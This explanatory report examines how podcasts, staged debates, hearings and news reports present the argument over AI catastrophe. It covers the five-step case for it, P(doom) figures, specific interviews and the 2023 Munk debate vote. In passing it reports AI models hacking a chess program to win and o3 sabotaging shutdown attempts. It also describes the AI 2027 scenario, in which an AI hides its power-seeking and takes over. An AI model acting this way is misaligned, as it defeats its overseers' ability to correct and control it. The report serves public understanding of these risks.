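# How podcasts, debates and testimony shape the public argument over AI catastrophe

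## What is being argued, and where does the public hear it?

The public argument over AI catastrophe is about whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity, or leave people permanently unable to direct their own future. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, early figures in computing, each raised a form of this worry before the technology existed. Until 2023 it was discussed mostly in specialist books, papers and internet forums. Most people who hear about it now do so through a podcast, a staged debate, a legislative hearing, or a news report about one of these.

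"AI catastrophe" here means human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of human power over the future, caused by AI. The term excludes lost jobs, bad medical advice and even a damaging wave of cyberattacks, however serious. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides the experts' fears into two paths, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Most of the dispute is about loss of control, which is harder to picture. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and more than 100 other experts define it in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which people could survive.

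### The case in five steps

Writers who fear a catastrophe put the case in different ways, but most versions come down to the same chain:

1. Very capable AI, better than people at most of the tasks that matter, is likely to arrive.
2. Its goals are hard to set, and hard to check afterwards.
3. A system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction, since correction would keep it from reaching them.
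4. Competition pushes developers to go ahead anyway.
5. The result could be irreversible.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a long analysis for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the classic numbered statement of the argument. It uses six premises, while the list above has five steps.

For step 1, Carlsmith requires only AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion), makes and carries out plans, and models the world well enough to represent what it would gain from power over people. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task, which step 1 is often taken to require. As evidence that such systems are coming, Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind,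 Anthropic and Meta AI have all named human-level or superhuman AI as their aim and have spent billions on it. Linch adds that most forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2022, for example, the median AI researcher in surveys didn't expect AI to write simple Python functions until 2027.

The second step rests on how developers make these systems. Programmers write ordinary software rule by rule, but a modern AI model learns from an enormous body of text, and its makers then reward some kinds of output and discourage others. Alignment means getting the system to pursue the goals its makers intend; a misaligned system pursues others. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two ways this can go wrong. First, the system may follow the letter of an instruction but not its intent. When researchers told AI models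 to win at chess, some hacked the game program so that it declared checkmate. Second, the system may learn a goal that merely coincided with the right one during training. One AI practised a simple video-game race in which a shiny coin always lay along the route. After the designers moved the coin, the AI kept veering off to get it and sometimes lost. Checking whether a system is aligned is also difficult. Bengio and the other experts found that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it looks.

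Step 3 is a claim about means and ends, but newcomers tend to find it the strangest step because it sounds like a claim about malice. A driver who wants to reach another city needs fuel, whatever the reason for the trip. Similarly, 80,000 Hours argues that a system can reach almost any long-term goal more easily if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and gathers resources. Linch stresses that the system need not hate anyone or be conscious. Carlsmith contrasts this with older technologies: nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but unlike a misaligned planner, it does not work against the people cleaning it up. Some laboratory evidence supports the argument. Palisade Research, which tests AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut it down, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown.

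An AI system could have a reason to seek power without being disposed to seek it. 80,000 Hours itself lists the objection that capable humans also have long-term goals, yet most do not try to seize power. Bengio and colleagues accordingly set out three separate requirements for loss of control: the capability to undermine control, the propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems showed early signs of the capabilities, but not at the level required.

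Step 4 explains why anyone would release a system that might be dangerous. The developer gets the profit, prestige or military advantage, while everyone shares the risk, which Carlsmith compares to carbon emissions. A developer that spends time on safety also falls behind its competitors, and each one that cuts corners pressures the rest to do the same. But Carlsmith does not treat the outcome as settled. Drug companies also race one another, yet drug safety has not generally collapsed, possibly because regulation, market forces and legal liability keep standards above some minimum. Whether AI will have a similar minimum is an empirical question that game theory cannot answer.

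The last step in the argument is how a bad accident could become permanent. In Carlsmith's version, misaligned systems first do a great deal of damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth. That would be a disaster, but well short of a catastrophe in the sense used here. Whether it becomes one depends on whether people notice and correct the problem in time. Linch gives two ways they might die before they can. A system might kill people to prevent them from interfering or building a rival, or people might die as a side effect of some project that took no account of them. Carlsmith's premise requires only that nearly all of humanity permanently lose power.

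The probability of the conclusion is the product of the probabilities of each step, assuming the earlier steps hold, so small disagreements about the steps compound. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 90% chance gets about 59% for the conclusion. Someone who gives each step 60% gets about 8%, though both people think each step is more likely than not. Carlsmith first calculated a probability of roughly 5% by 2070, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

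### The main replies

Critics dispute different steps of the argument. Some reject step 1, saying that current methods are running into permanent limits and that superintelligence will not arrive soon, if ever. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, which is hostile to this view, associates it with the psychologist Gary Marcus. Others, such as the AI scientist Yann LeCun, reject steps 3 and 5, arguing that a machine can be highly intelligent without any drive to preserve itself or to dominate. The objection to step 2 is that engineers may solve the problem in the ordinary course of business, because a system that ignores what its users mean is a poor product. The objection to step 4 is that institutions will adapt through law, liability and inspection, as they did for medicines. A final group disputes none of the five steps but argues that the harm AI already does should take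 priority. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) lists people wrongly denied state benefits and refugees refused asylum over a mistranslation.

Of these replies, the claim that progress has stalled has become harder to make. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described "breathtaking leaps" over the previous year in autonomy, cyber capability and the use of AI to speed up AI research. The reported advances do not bear directly on whether a capable system would seek power or whether regulators could keep up with it.

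### P(doom)

P(doom) is a speaker's stated probability of an AI catastrophe. The "P" stands for probability, and "doom" began as a dark joke. The earliest known use dates from May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler wrote it in a comment on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and, increasingly, AI. Tyler was a doubter who asked why people had so consistently put the figure too high, and he was writing about the end of the world in general, not AI in particular. The term then spread among forum members and AI researchers as shorthand. It reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, when Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists behind modern AI, began to warn of the dangers.

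A P(doom) figure on its own leaves out most of what a listener needs to use it. As Axios notes, some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Speakers also use different time spans, or none, so one person could hold all three of the following views without contradiction. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", without specifying an event or a date. Carlsmith puts the chance of disempowerment by 2070 at more than 10%.

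Some estimates also depend on an assumption that listeners never hear. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a large survey of AI researchers, and objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that some of its questions told respondents to assume that a machine better than humans at every task will one day exist. Hinton, whose own figure is between 10% and 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess". King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, would drop the term, and advises speakers to define the exact class of events they mean, or to use plain language with listeners who do not think in probabilities.

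### Four places to hear it

Carlsmith takes dozens of pages to lay out the five steps. The public hears them in much shorter formats, which differ in who controls what gets left out. The table gives the usual arrangement for each format.

| Format | Usual length | Who picks the speakers | Who sets the questions | Is an opponent present? | Who listens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long podcast | One to three hours, sometimes more | The host | The host | Usually not, unless the host takes the part | People who chose the show, and others who see clips |
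| Staged debate | About 90 minutes | The organiser, who fills two sides | The organiser words the motion; a moderator steers | Yes, by design | A ticket-buying audience, then online viewers |
| Legislative hearing | Two to three hours, with about five minutes for each witness's opening | The committee's leaders, with some places for the minority party | Committee members, in short turns | Sometimes, but witnesses do not question each other | Lawmakers, their staff, reporters and a small public |
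| News report | A few hundred to about a thousand words, or a few minutes on air | The reporter and editor | The reporter | Often, as a quoted line or two | The widest public, much of which sees only the headline |

A podcast guest has time to explain every step of an argument but may face no one whose job is to dispute it. Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, opened an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo by calling him "herald of the apocalypse". Douthat then said that after reading Kokotajlo's forecast, he spent about two hours on dark thoughts before work and children took over his attention. His account shows how someone can find an argument alarming without ranking it high among their concerns. Researchers call that ranking salience.

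A debate guarantees that each speaker faces an opponent, but it reduces a many-sided dispute to a single motion with two answers. Hearings give speakers more formal authority than podcasts or debates do, but each opening statement lasts only a few minutes, and the follow-up questions come from politicians with their own aims.

News reports differ from the other three because they often draw on what somebody said there. Axios's guide to how AI could kill everyone listed five prominent people's estimates of the odds in a few lines. The estimates ranged from computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to LeCun's "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The list shows how far apart the two are, but not which of the five steps they disagree about.

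### From one sentence in 2023 to the autumn of 2026

The shortest influential version of the case is a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it. They included Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Meta's leaders did not sign.

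The statement on AI extinction was deliberately short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the preamble, more than twice as long as the statement, presented the brevity as a way to overcome the difficulty of voicing such concerns. In a forum post, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, the organisers said they hoped to widen the range of opinions that people could respectably hold.

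This worked very well for gathering signatures, and it left the statement with none of the five steps. The sentence has no mechanism, date or probability, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it. The organisers' own headline, on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), went further than the statement by putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed that the risk deserves priority alongside nuclear war, which is a weaker claim than saying the two risks are similar in size.

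The main public events around it run as follows:

- **March 2023:** More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, as Goudarzi (2023) reported.
- **May 2023:** Altman testifies before a US Senate subcommittee, two weeks before the one-sentence statement.
- **June 2023:** The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, stage a debate in Toronto on whether AI poses an existential threat.
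- **July 2023:** Amodei, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell testify before the same subcommittee.
- **November 2023:** The British government hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
- **May 2025:** Douthat interviews Kokotajlo.
- **September 2025:** Amodei gives Axios the 25% figure.
- **February 2026:** Bengio and colleagues publish the second International AI Safety Report.
- **September 2026:** Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning that draws more than 110 million views on X, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, calls senators to a briefing on AI's dangers.

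## What does a long podcast interview let through?

A long podcast has time for all five steps of the case for catastrophe and the replies to them, but hosts use that time very differently. A listener may learn how a forecaster's model works or hear about the guest's family history, and the difference starts with who takes part in the interview.

### Who gets invited, and who accepts

Some hosts choose guests to serve a stated purpose. Daniel Filan describes his show AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, as conversations with researchers about their work and how it might reduce the risk of AI permanently curtailing humanity's potential. Someone who thinks the risk is imaginary has no such work to discuss, but other kinds of dissenters do appear. In AXRP's *48* (2026), Filan interviewed Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to the leading AI labs and thinks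 property rights could keep people safe among much cleverer machines. 80,000 Hours' *2025 Highlight-o-thon* (2025) includes both Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who discusses how hard early regulation is to undo.

General-interest hosts want well-known guests who can talk freely, and many people inside the AI companies can't. In June 2025 Steven Bartlett, who hosts *The Diary of a CEO*, told Geoffrey Hinton that people still working in the industry will often speak to him privately but hesitate to do so openly. Hinton answered that he was old and unemployed and so could say what he liked (The Singju Post, 2025). This favours guests who have left the companies, and they may well know things that outsiders don't. But those who resigned because they were worried are a poor sample of everyone who worked beside them.

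On a show with a wide range of guests, listeners can hear both sides, though months apart. The forum post *Joe Rogan on AI safety* notes that in June 2025 Rogan spent about twelve minutes appalled at a proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation. Not long before, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had objected on Rogan's show to the Biden administration's plans to regulate AI. In July Rogan interviewed Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks catastrophe is all but certain. Because they appeared separately, Andreessen and Yampolskiy did not have to answer each other's arguments.

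One attempt to collect P(doom) figures shows the effect of this selection. A developer built a search tool covering 392 episodes of *80,000 Hours*, AXRP, the *Dwarkesh Podcast* and similar shows, searched for P(doom), and posted the results on a forum as a range from 10% to 99%. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, was near the top, and the philosopher Will MacAskill was near the bottom, at 10 to 20%. Readers objected that the range left out everybody with a lower figure and everybody who refuses to give one, and the developer agreed. Sceptics such as the prominent AI scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng seldom appear on these shows, and when such people do appear, they dispute the premise and give no number. The range therefore covers only people who go on AI safety podcasts and are willing to give a figure, and it is very different from the range of expert opinion.

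### Hinton for ninety minutes, Lifland for a hundred and sixty

An interview on AXRP, a specialist show, offers a comparison with Bartlett's. In *50* (2026), Filan questions Eli Lifland, an author of *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario led by Kokotajlo, describes AI taking over AI research, improving itself very quickly, and, in one of two endings, killing nearly everyone. The table shows what happened to each of the five steps.

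| Step | Hinton, with Bartlett | Lifland, with Filan |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI is likely | Defended: digital systems can pool what they learn, and superintelligence may be 10 to 20 years off | Defended for almost an hour, with a model of how AI speeds up AI research |
| Its goals are hard to set and check | Stated as an open question, with a tiger cub as the comparison | Told as a story of training going wrong, with no estimate of how likely that is |
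| It would have reason to resist correction | Not argued: the AI might decide it doesn't need people | Partly argued: the system comes to want power for its own sake and hides this |
| Competition pushes developers on | Defended briefly: countries and companies race, and AI is too useful to stop | Built into the plot, with one dominant company that Lifland now thinks was a bad guess |
| The result could be irreversible | Asserted: nobody could stop a superintelligence that wanted to be rid of people | Defended: people hand over so many decisions and so much industry that they cannot take them back |

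The chapter times for *Godfather of AI*, Bartlett's ninety-minute interview with Hinton on The Diary Of A CEO, show about 12 minutes on Hinton's life, including a great-great-grandfather who founded Boolean algebra. Another 18 minutes covered cyberattacks, engineered viruses, election interference, online echo chambers and autonomous weapons, with a digression on regulation. These dangers all come from how people might use AI, though Hinton had said at the start that he talks mainly about the other danger, AI that decides it doesn't need us. The chapter on keeping AI from taking over lasts less than two minutes, about a quarter of the length of the chapter on whether machines will have feelings, but Hinton also discusses takeover elsewhere in the episode.

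Bartlett did raise objections, usually as things other people believe. One was that people also expected the atomic bomb to finish them, and they are still here. Hinton replied that the bomb was good for only one thing, while AI is useful for so many that nobody will stop building it. That explains why development will continue, but not why it would end in disaster. Later Bartlett mentioned the common belief that one can just turn a computer off. Hinton answered by explaining why digital minds are superior. He said identical copies can share what they learn by averaging trillions of connection strengths, and anyone who has stored those strengths can rebuild the system after its hardware is destroyed. This is a good explanation of how an AI could survive being switched off, but it gives no reason the AI would object. Hinton never gave the argument about means and ends, and Bartlett didn't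 ask for a reason. A newcomer could listen to the whole episode and still think the argument about AI catastrophe depends on machines turning malicious.

Bartlett also let several factual claims go unchallenged. Hinton said, without giving a source, that cyberattacks rose about twelvefold in a year. He said twice that the law obliges companies to maximise profits, though company law generally gives directors far more discretion than that. Bartlett himself offered a still weaker claim, which listeners cannot check. A billionaire friend had told him that the head of one of the biggest AI companies privately expects a dystopian world without work and doesn't care about the harm, and Bartlett concluded that the executive was lying in interviews. Hinton tried to guess which of three people it was.

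Filan's interview is better on nearly all of these counts, mainly because he knew the material. He had read an outside critic's attack on the forecast and the team's response, and when they recorded the episode he worked at METR, the organisation whose measurements Lifland relies on. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then finds the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time. Filan gave the latest figure as about 14 hours. If that length doubled at a steady rate, it would grow exponentially. Lifland expects each doubling to take less effort than the one before. He reasons that an AI that outdid people at everything would succeed at tasks of any length, and a curve that has to reach infinity must at some point rise faster than an exponential.

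But this doesn't show when the curve bends. Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same past data and get an equally legitimate forecast of 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland accepted the point and called the reliance on intuition "an unavoidable problem currently with timelines forecasting". He also described a mistake in the original model, in which an AI that doubled the speed of research also doubled the rate of progress, even though easy discoveries run out. After various corrections, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything moved from 2028 to 2030, though Lifland added that newer models might bring the dates forward again.

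The interview was long enough to cover some of the mathematics. In the team's newer model, each tenfold gain in software efficiency raises research output by M powers of ten, and the next tenfold gain requires β powers of ten more accumulated research. If M is greater than β, progress keeps accelerating without extra chips, because research output grows faster than the research needed for the next gain. Better software can't sustain the acceleration by itself if M is smaller. Lifland estimates β from the record of the past decade or so, and M partly from surveys about how much better the best researchers are than typical ones at choosing experiments. A critic who thinks the modelled takeoff is too fast can therefore dispute either estimate.

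The interview shows that the team had little to go on in deciding whether the AI would be misaligned. When Filan asked how they had settled the question, Lifland said that their answer was the team's median view going in, that such views are hard to change, and that he himself was "generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well". Filan then established that there was no forecast for alignment comparable to the one for speed. The interview spent about 57 minutes on capabilities and 13 on the AI's goals, even though the goals decide whether the story ends in disaster, since AI becomes just as powerful in the happier ending.

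Filan questioned the later steps too. He asked why the AI in the story manages to align its successor at the first attempt when people find it so hard to align an AI. Lifland answered that it would put perhaps a thousand times more effort into the problem than human researchers could. Filan also raised Assadi's argument that AIs that expect to be overtaken by better AIs have a reason to respect the property of obsolete humans, because they may be robbed themselves once they are obsolete. Lifland replied that intelligence has limits, so the line of ever-better successors would end. More than two hours in, Filan asked whether a misaligned AI would really kill everyone, and Lifland put the chance below 50%, since keeping people alive would take very little of its resources. A takeover that spared people would still be a catastrophe, but the estimate is striking because Lifland co-wrote a story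 whose likelier ending is a mass killing.

Still, Filan mostly questioned details of the scenario, such as the year, the number of companies and the length of the delay before the takeover. He and Lifland hardly discussed the possibility that progress stalls or that a very intelligent system has no interest in power, so listeners who find either one plausible would have to look elsewhere for arguments.

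### Hosts who argue back

A host can argue the other side. In 2023 Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, for four hours. The notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* direct listeners who are short on time to a stretch of more than an hour in which the two debate Patel's main reasons for thinking doom is unlikely.

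Liron Shapira has built a show on this approach. The stated mission of *Doom Debates* is to raise awareness of "imminent extinction" from AI and to improve the quality of debate about it. Shapira puts his own P(doom) at about 50%. He keeps a list of objections to the case for doom, which he calls the Doom Train, and leads guests through it. He also asks every guest for their P(doom), a question introduced by a jingle.

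A podcast host can challenge a guest even when the two largely agree. When Shapira interviewed the engineer Carl Feynman in 2025, their outlooks were close, so Shapira argued for the views of people who weren't there. One view, held by researchers at AI companies, was that friendly AIs as able as the greatest mathematicians would solve alignment for us. Feynman answered that rival organisations would build systems with rival aims and that people would be squeezed out in the struggle. Shapira pointed out that this was a new objection, because a moment earlier they had been worrying about AIs that deceive their makers.

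Shapira pressed Feynman less on his number. When Feynman said 43%, Shapira asked only whether it had gone down. A reader commenting on the published transcript took the unrounded figure as a sign of careful forecasting. Feynman then explained in a comment that he had started from 50% "based on feels" and nudged it up or down with the news.

Shapira's second interview with the economist Noah Smith, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, shows how patient questioning can clarify an estimate. Smith, whose newsletter has 441,000 subscribers, gave a figure of 0.1% in December 2025, and Shapira begins from there. Smith's new figure is about 10%, but it covers extinction or the collapse of civilisation, while the 0.1% covered only total extinction. Smith said he would earlier have put collapse at perhaps 1%, so the comparable rise is tenfold rather than hundredfold.

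Shapira then asked what Smith would have said a year earlier. "Probably about ten percent," Smith replied, and Shapira said he had thought they were announcing a big update. They needed several more exchanges to establish what had changed. Smith's estimate of the danger from superintelligence had barely moved, but he had started to take seriously the danger of an extremely capable and completely obedient AI in the hands of someone who wants to kill a great many people. He compares such an AI to a genie and superintelligence to a god, and thinks genies will arrive first. He was impressed by how long AI agents can now work towards a goal a person has set without drifting from it.

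This is close to the opposite of the usual worry about misalignment, and it leads Smith to conclude that reports of AI agents going rogue lower his P(doom), which sounds absurd when quoted without his reasons. He argued that an agent that disobeys is less useful to a murderer, and that small accidents frighten society into taking precautions before a large one. On that reasoning, o3's sabotage of attempts to shut it down ought to be mildly reassuring. Shapira first guessed at the explanation and got it wrong, and Smith told him to ask instead of guessing.

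The conversation also shows how weakly supported Smith's 10% is. He had asked several AI models for an estimate, got answers of about 1.5%, and "badgered" them until they reached 10%. He also relied on a 2023 study of forecasters whose answers clustered near zero and near 10%. When Shapira asked whether the survivors of a collapse could rebuild, Smith declined to give a number. Shapira proposed 5% for a permanent disaster and later used that figure to compare their positions, and Smith did not object. This report does not count a collapse that people recover from as a catastrophe, so Smith never gave his own estimate of the risk it covers.

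Long interviews also bring good news. StationLM's *Alignment with Awakening*, a machine-made summary of another podcast, describes David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, explaining why his estimate of the risk fell from 70% to 5%. The host doubted some of his optimistic claims.

Running time matters less than either critics or defenders of these shows suppose. Critics say that friendly hosts leave claims unchecked, and defenders reply that only a long interview has room to explain a mechanism. Both are partly right, but Shapira got further into Smith's reasoning in 47 minutes than Bartlett got into Hinton's in about twice that time. Shapira and Filan both knew enough to notice when an answer had missed the question.

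Even a well-informed host who takes the worry seriously may not be enough for an audience of newcomers. Yudkowsky had such a host on Ezra Klein's podcast, and people who follow the subject closely disagreed about the result. Some thought the interview was nearly ideal for outsiders. Others noticed that popular listener comments called Yudkowsky a poor communicator, and they thought the shorter format had left too large a gap between Klein's questions and Yudkowsky's answers. AXRP would lose most of those listeners soon after the mathematics began.

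### The version for people who never press play

Many more people see an episode's title than hear its second hour. The title of Hinton's episode of The Diary Of A CEO attributes the words "We've Already Lost Control!" to him, but the transcript contains no such remark. He told Bartlett that there was still a chance of building AI that won't want to take over, and that he was agnostic about the outcome. The blurb advertised "a real 20% chance" of human extinction, but Hinton said 10 to 20% and called that "just gut". The show also promised to reveal how speaking out got him "SILENCED". In the interview, Hinton said that Google encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety, and that he censored himself because criticising an employer felt wrong.

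A year later the show did much the same to Kokotajlo. The title of The Diary Of A CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026) gives a 70% chance of AI "going horribly wrong", but the blurb changes this to a 70% chance of human extinction. The two are different because a takeover might well leave people alive, as Lifland's answer to Filan shows.

News articles and clips bring episodes to more people, sometimes long after the interview. Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan’s Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI* condensed Rogan's conversation with Yampolskiy into a four-minute read, which opens with the suggestion that AI might already be hiding its real abilities. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who appeared on Patel's show, mentions people reposting parts of that interview in mid-2026. Gwern also relays the claim that hardly anyone who watches the show will read a transcript of it.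 If so, most people who saw the title of Hinton's interview probably didn't read the transcript, where they could have noticed that he never said those words.

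## What do staged debates and live events do to the argument, and what do their votes measure?

A staged debate supplies an opponent, which most podcast interviews lack. In the Oxford style, two teams argue for and against a motion, a single sentence that the organiser fixes in advance. Each team gets equal time, and the audience votes before and after the speeches. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the American series Intelligence Squared, the team whose share of the vote rises more wins. A team can therefore win while most of the audience still disagrees with it.

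### Toronto, June 2023

On 22 June 2023, about three weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the Munk Debates held such a vote before a sold-out hall in Toronto, according to its *Munk Dialogue on AI*. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had helped lead the call for a six-month pause that March. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

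The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four debaters just beforehand, and The Hub (2023) published the transcripts. Griffiths told Mitchell that the organisers had deliberately chosen "a high bar". On stage he used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers both extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of humanity's potential. This definition is close to the meaning of AI catastrophe in this report.

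The motion specified no date or probability, so each side interpreted it in the way that helped its case. In closing, Tegmark told the audience to vote yes if they thought the chance was above zero. Mitchell talked about the foreseeable future, and her side conceded that the risk was not zero but called it negligible. Someone who expected a 3% chance of catastrophe by 2100 should have voted yes on Tegmark's reading and probably no on Mitchell's, so two people with the same forecast could have cast opposite votes.

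Each debater had six minutes to open and three to rebut, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and then closing statements. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, gives the arguments in order, though it garbles some names.

Tegmark began with the "blast radius" of technology, which has grown from rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons. He then described three ways that superhuman AI could end humanity. Its goals might conflict with ours, and people have wiped out other species that way, often without meaning to. Somebody might order an obedient AI to kill. Or companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions might outcompete those that don't, until people have voluntarily handed over control and are no longer needed.

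LeCun conceded that current systems might be uncontrollable and proposed a different design, objective-driven AI. It would act only to meet the objectives its makers set, within safety constraints, and its makers could build in emotions such as empathy. He compared making AI safe to making turbojets safe, which took engineers decades.

Bengio argued that the brain is a biological machine, so science gives no reason to think people can't build equally intelligent ones. Digital machines would have the added advantages of absorbing more data and sharing what they learn. He expected superhuman machines within a few years to a few decades. He warned that someone might misuse them, or that they might acquire the goal of preserving themselves and leave people at their mercy.

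Mitchell said all of this was speculation without scientific evidence. She called it a fallacy to imagine a machine smarter than people in every respect that does not realise that someone who asks it to fix climate change wants humanity to survive. Terrorists could attack with or without AI, she said, and any plot to kill everyone would have to get past many layers of institutions and technology. She also warned that talk of extinction distracts from disinformation, bias and other harms AI already causes.

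Bengio and Tegmark made much the same case, but their opponents, Mitchell and LeCun, made two different ones. A forum post, *Munk Debate on AI*, observes that Mitchell's central view was that superhuman AI is too far off to take seriously, and that LeCun did not seem to share it. LeCun thought engineers could make such machines safe. Of the five steps, Mitchell mainly disputed the first and LeCun the later ones.

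This is fair, because an argument that depends on several steps fails if any one of them does. A listener who gave each objection an even chance of being right, and treated the two as independent, would think there was a 25% chance that both were wrong. But a vote on a yes-or-no motion doesn't show which objection persuaded people, or whether they noticed that the two speakers disagreed with each other.

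### Answers to a slightly different question

The debaters did not fully engage with each other on some of the most important points. Bengio's point about self-preservation is the argument about means and ends. A system whose only goal is to finish its task still has a reason to avoid being switched off. LeCun replied that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. According to The Hub, he had told Griffiths the same thing earlier, with the example of orangutans, which are clever but don't want to dominate anybody. But Bengio's argument requires no such desire. LeCun's stronger reply was that engineers could design the objectives so that a system's reason to avoid being switched off never prevails. That depends on whether his design works, and in the interview he admitted that "we don't know if it works", because his team hadn't built it. The summary of his speech includes the turbojets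 and his confidence but leaves out this warning.

Bengio and Tegmark only partly answered Mitchell's point about common sense. They said that intelligence is a tool for good or bad ends, and that a cleverer Hitler would have been worse. The direct reply is that a machine could understand exactly what people want and not care. A commenter on von Wendt (2023), *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, thought they had missed their chance to say this.

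LeCun responded to the concern about misuse by saying that good people outnumber bad ones and will have more powerful AI. He pointed out that social networks already rely on AI to remove hate speech, and said there was no reason to think the attacker would always have the advantage. These points are reassuring about most crimes, but not about extinction, which a defence would have to prevent every time.

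Tegmark's opponents did reply to his third danger, that AI would outcompete people. They said people had adapted to writing and to calculators without losing their agency. Tegmark's side responded that earlier machines took over physical work and left people the mental work, whereas superhuman AI would outperform them at both. Video Highlight records no answer to that.

Tegmark also kept asking for numbers, with little success. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid strike, and Mitchell would not give a figure. Von Wendt's table of the debaters' positions listed one figure from the evening, 10 to 50%, as Bengio's probability of catastrophe. Bengio wrote in to say that the estimate was for superhuman AI, with or without a catastrophe, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

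### What the three points mean

The audience voted by phone before the speeches, 67% for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting application failed at the end, so Griffiths tried a show of hands, promised to email ticket buyers a ballot within 24 hours, and called the debate a draw for the time being.

The emailed vote was 64% to 36%, according to a reader who copied the figures from the organiser's site. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a 3% swing and a win for the opponents. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gave the opponents a gain of 4%. Rounding could explain that difference, since a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is nearly 4 points, but not the 61% final support reported in von Wendt's post.

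A week after the event, Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but the votes don't show how many people did. The 3 points are a net swing, the change in one side's share between the two votes, and people who move in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 100 people vote both times and support falls from 67 to 64. If 3 supporters became opponents and nobody else moved, 3% changed their minds. If 20 supporters became opponents and 17 opponents became supporters, 37% did.

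More generally, let *a* be the share of the audience who leave the supporters and *b* the share who join them. The net swing is *a* − *b*, which here is 3, and the gross change is *a* + *b*, or 3 + 2*b*. Since only 33% started out against the motion, *b* can be anything from 0 to 33. From the two totals, we can tell only that the gross change was between 3% and 69%. To find the exact figure, the organisers would have had to link each person's second vote to their first.

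Even that range depends on the same people having voted both times. The number who answered the email is unknown, and those who answered may have differed from those who didn't. If nobody changed their mind but 50% of supporters and 57% of opponents returned the ballot, perhaps because the opponents were keener to register a win, the published result would still be 64% to 36%.

Zhang and colleagues say that a rule based on the change in votes separates persuasion from the audience's prior leaning, but it does so only partly, because the larger camp has more people to lose. If 9% of each camp in Toronto had switched, the supporters would have lost about 6 of every 100 people in the audience and gained about 3. That is a 3-point swing to the opponents, even though both teams would have been equally good at converting the other side's voters. The supporters also faced what researchers call a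 ceiling effect, because they started so high that they could gain at most 33 points, while their opponents could gain 67.

The Munk vote is weak evidence that LeCun and Mitchell were more persuasive, and no evidence that the audience was hard to move. It does show that most of those who voted still supported the motion afterwards. But the voters had bought tickets to hear about AI as an existential threat, or had come with someone who did, so their 67% is not an estimate of what Canadians thought.

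### What wins a debate

Larger collections of debates give a better idea of what sways a live audience, although neither of the two main studies is about AI. Zhang and colleagues analysed 108 Intelligence Squared debates held in the United States between 2006 and 2015. Each debater speaks for seven minutes, the teams then argue for about half an hour, and each debater closes with a two-minute speech. The audience can vote "undecided", which the Toronto audience could not.

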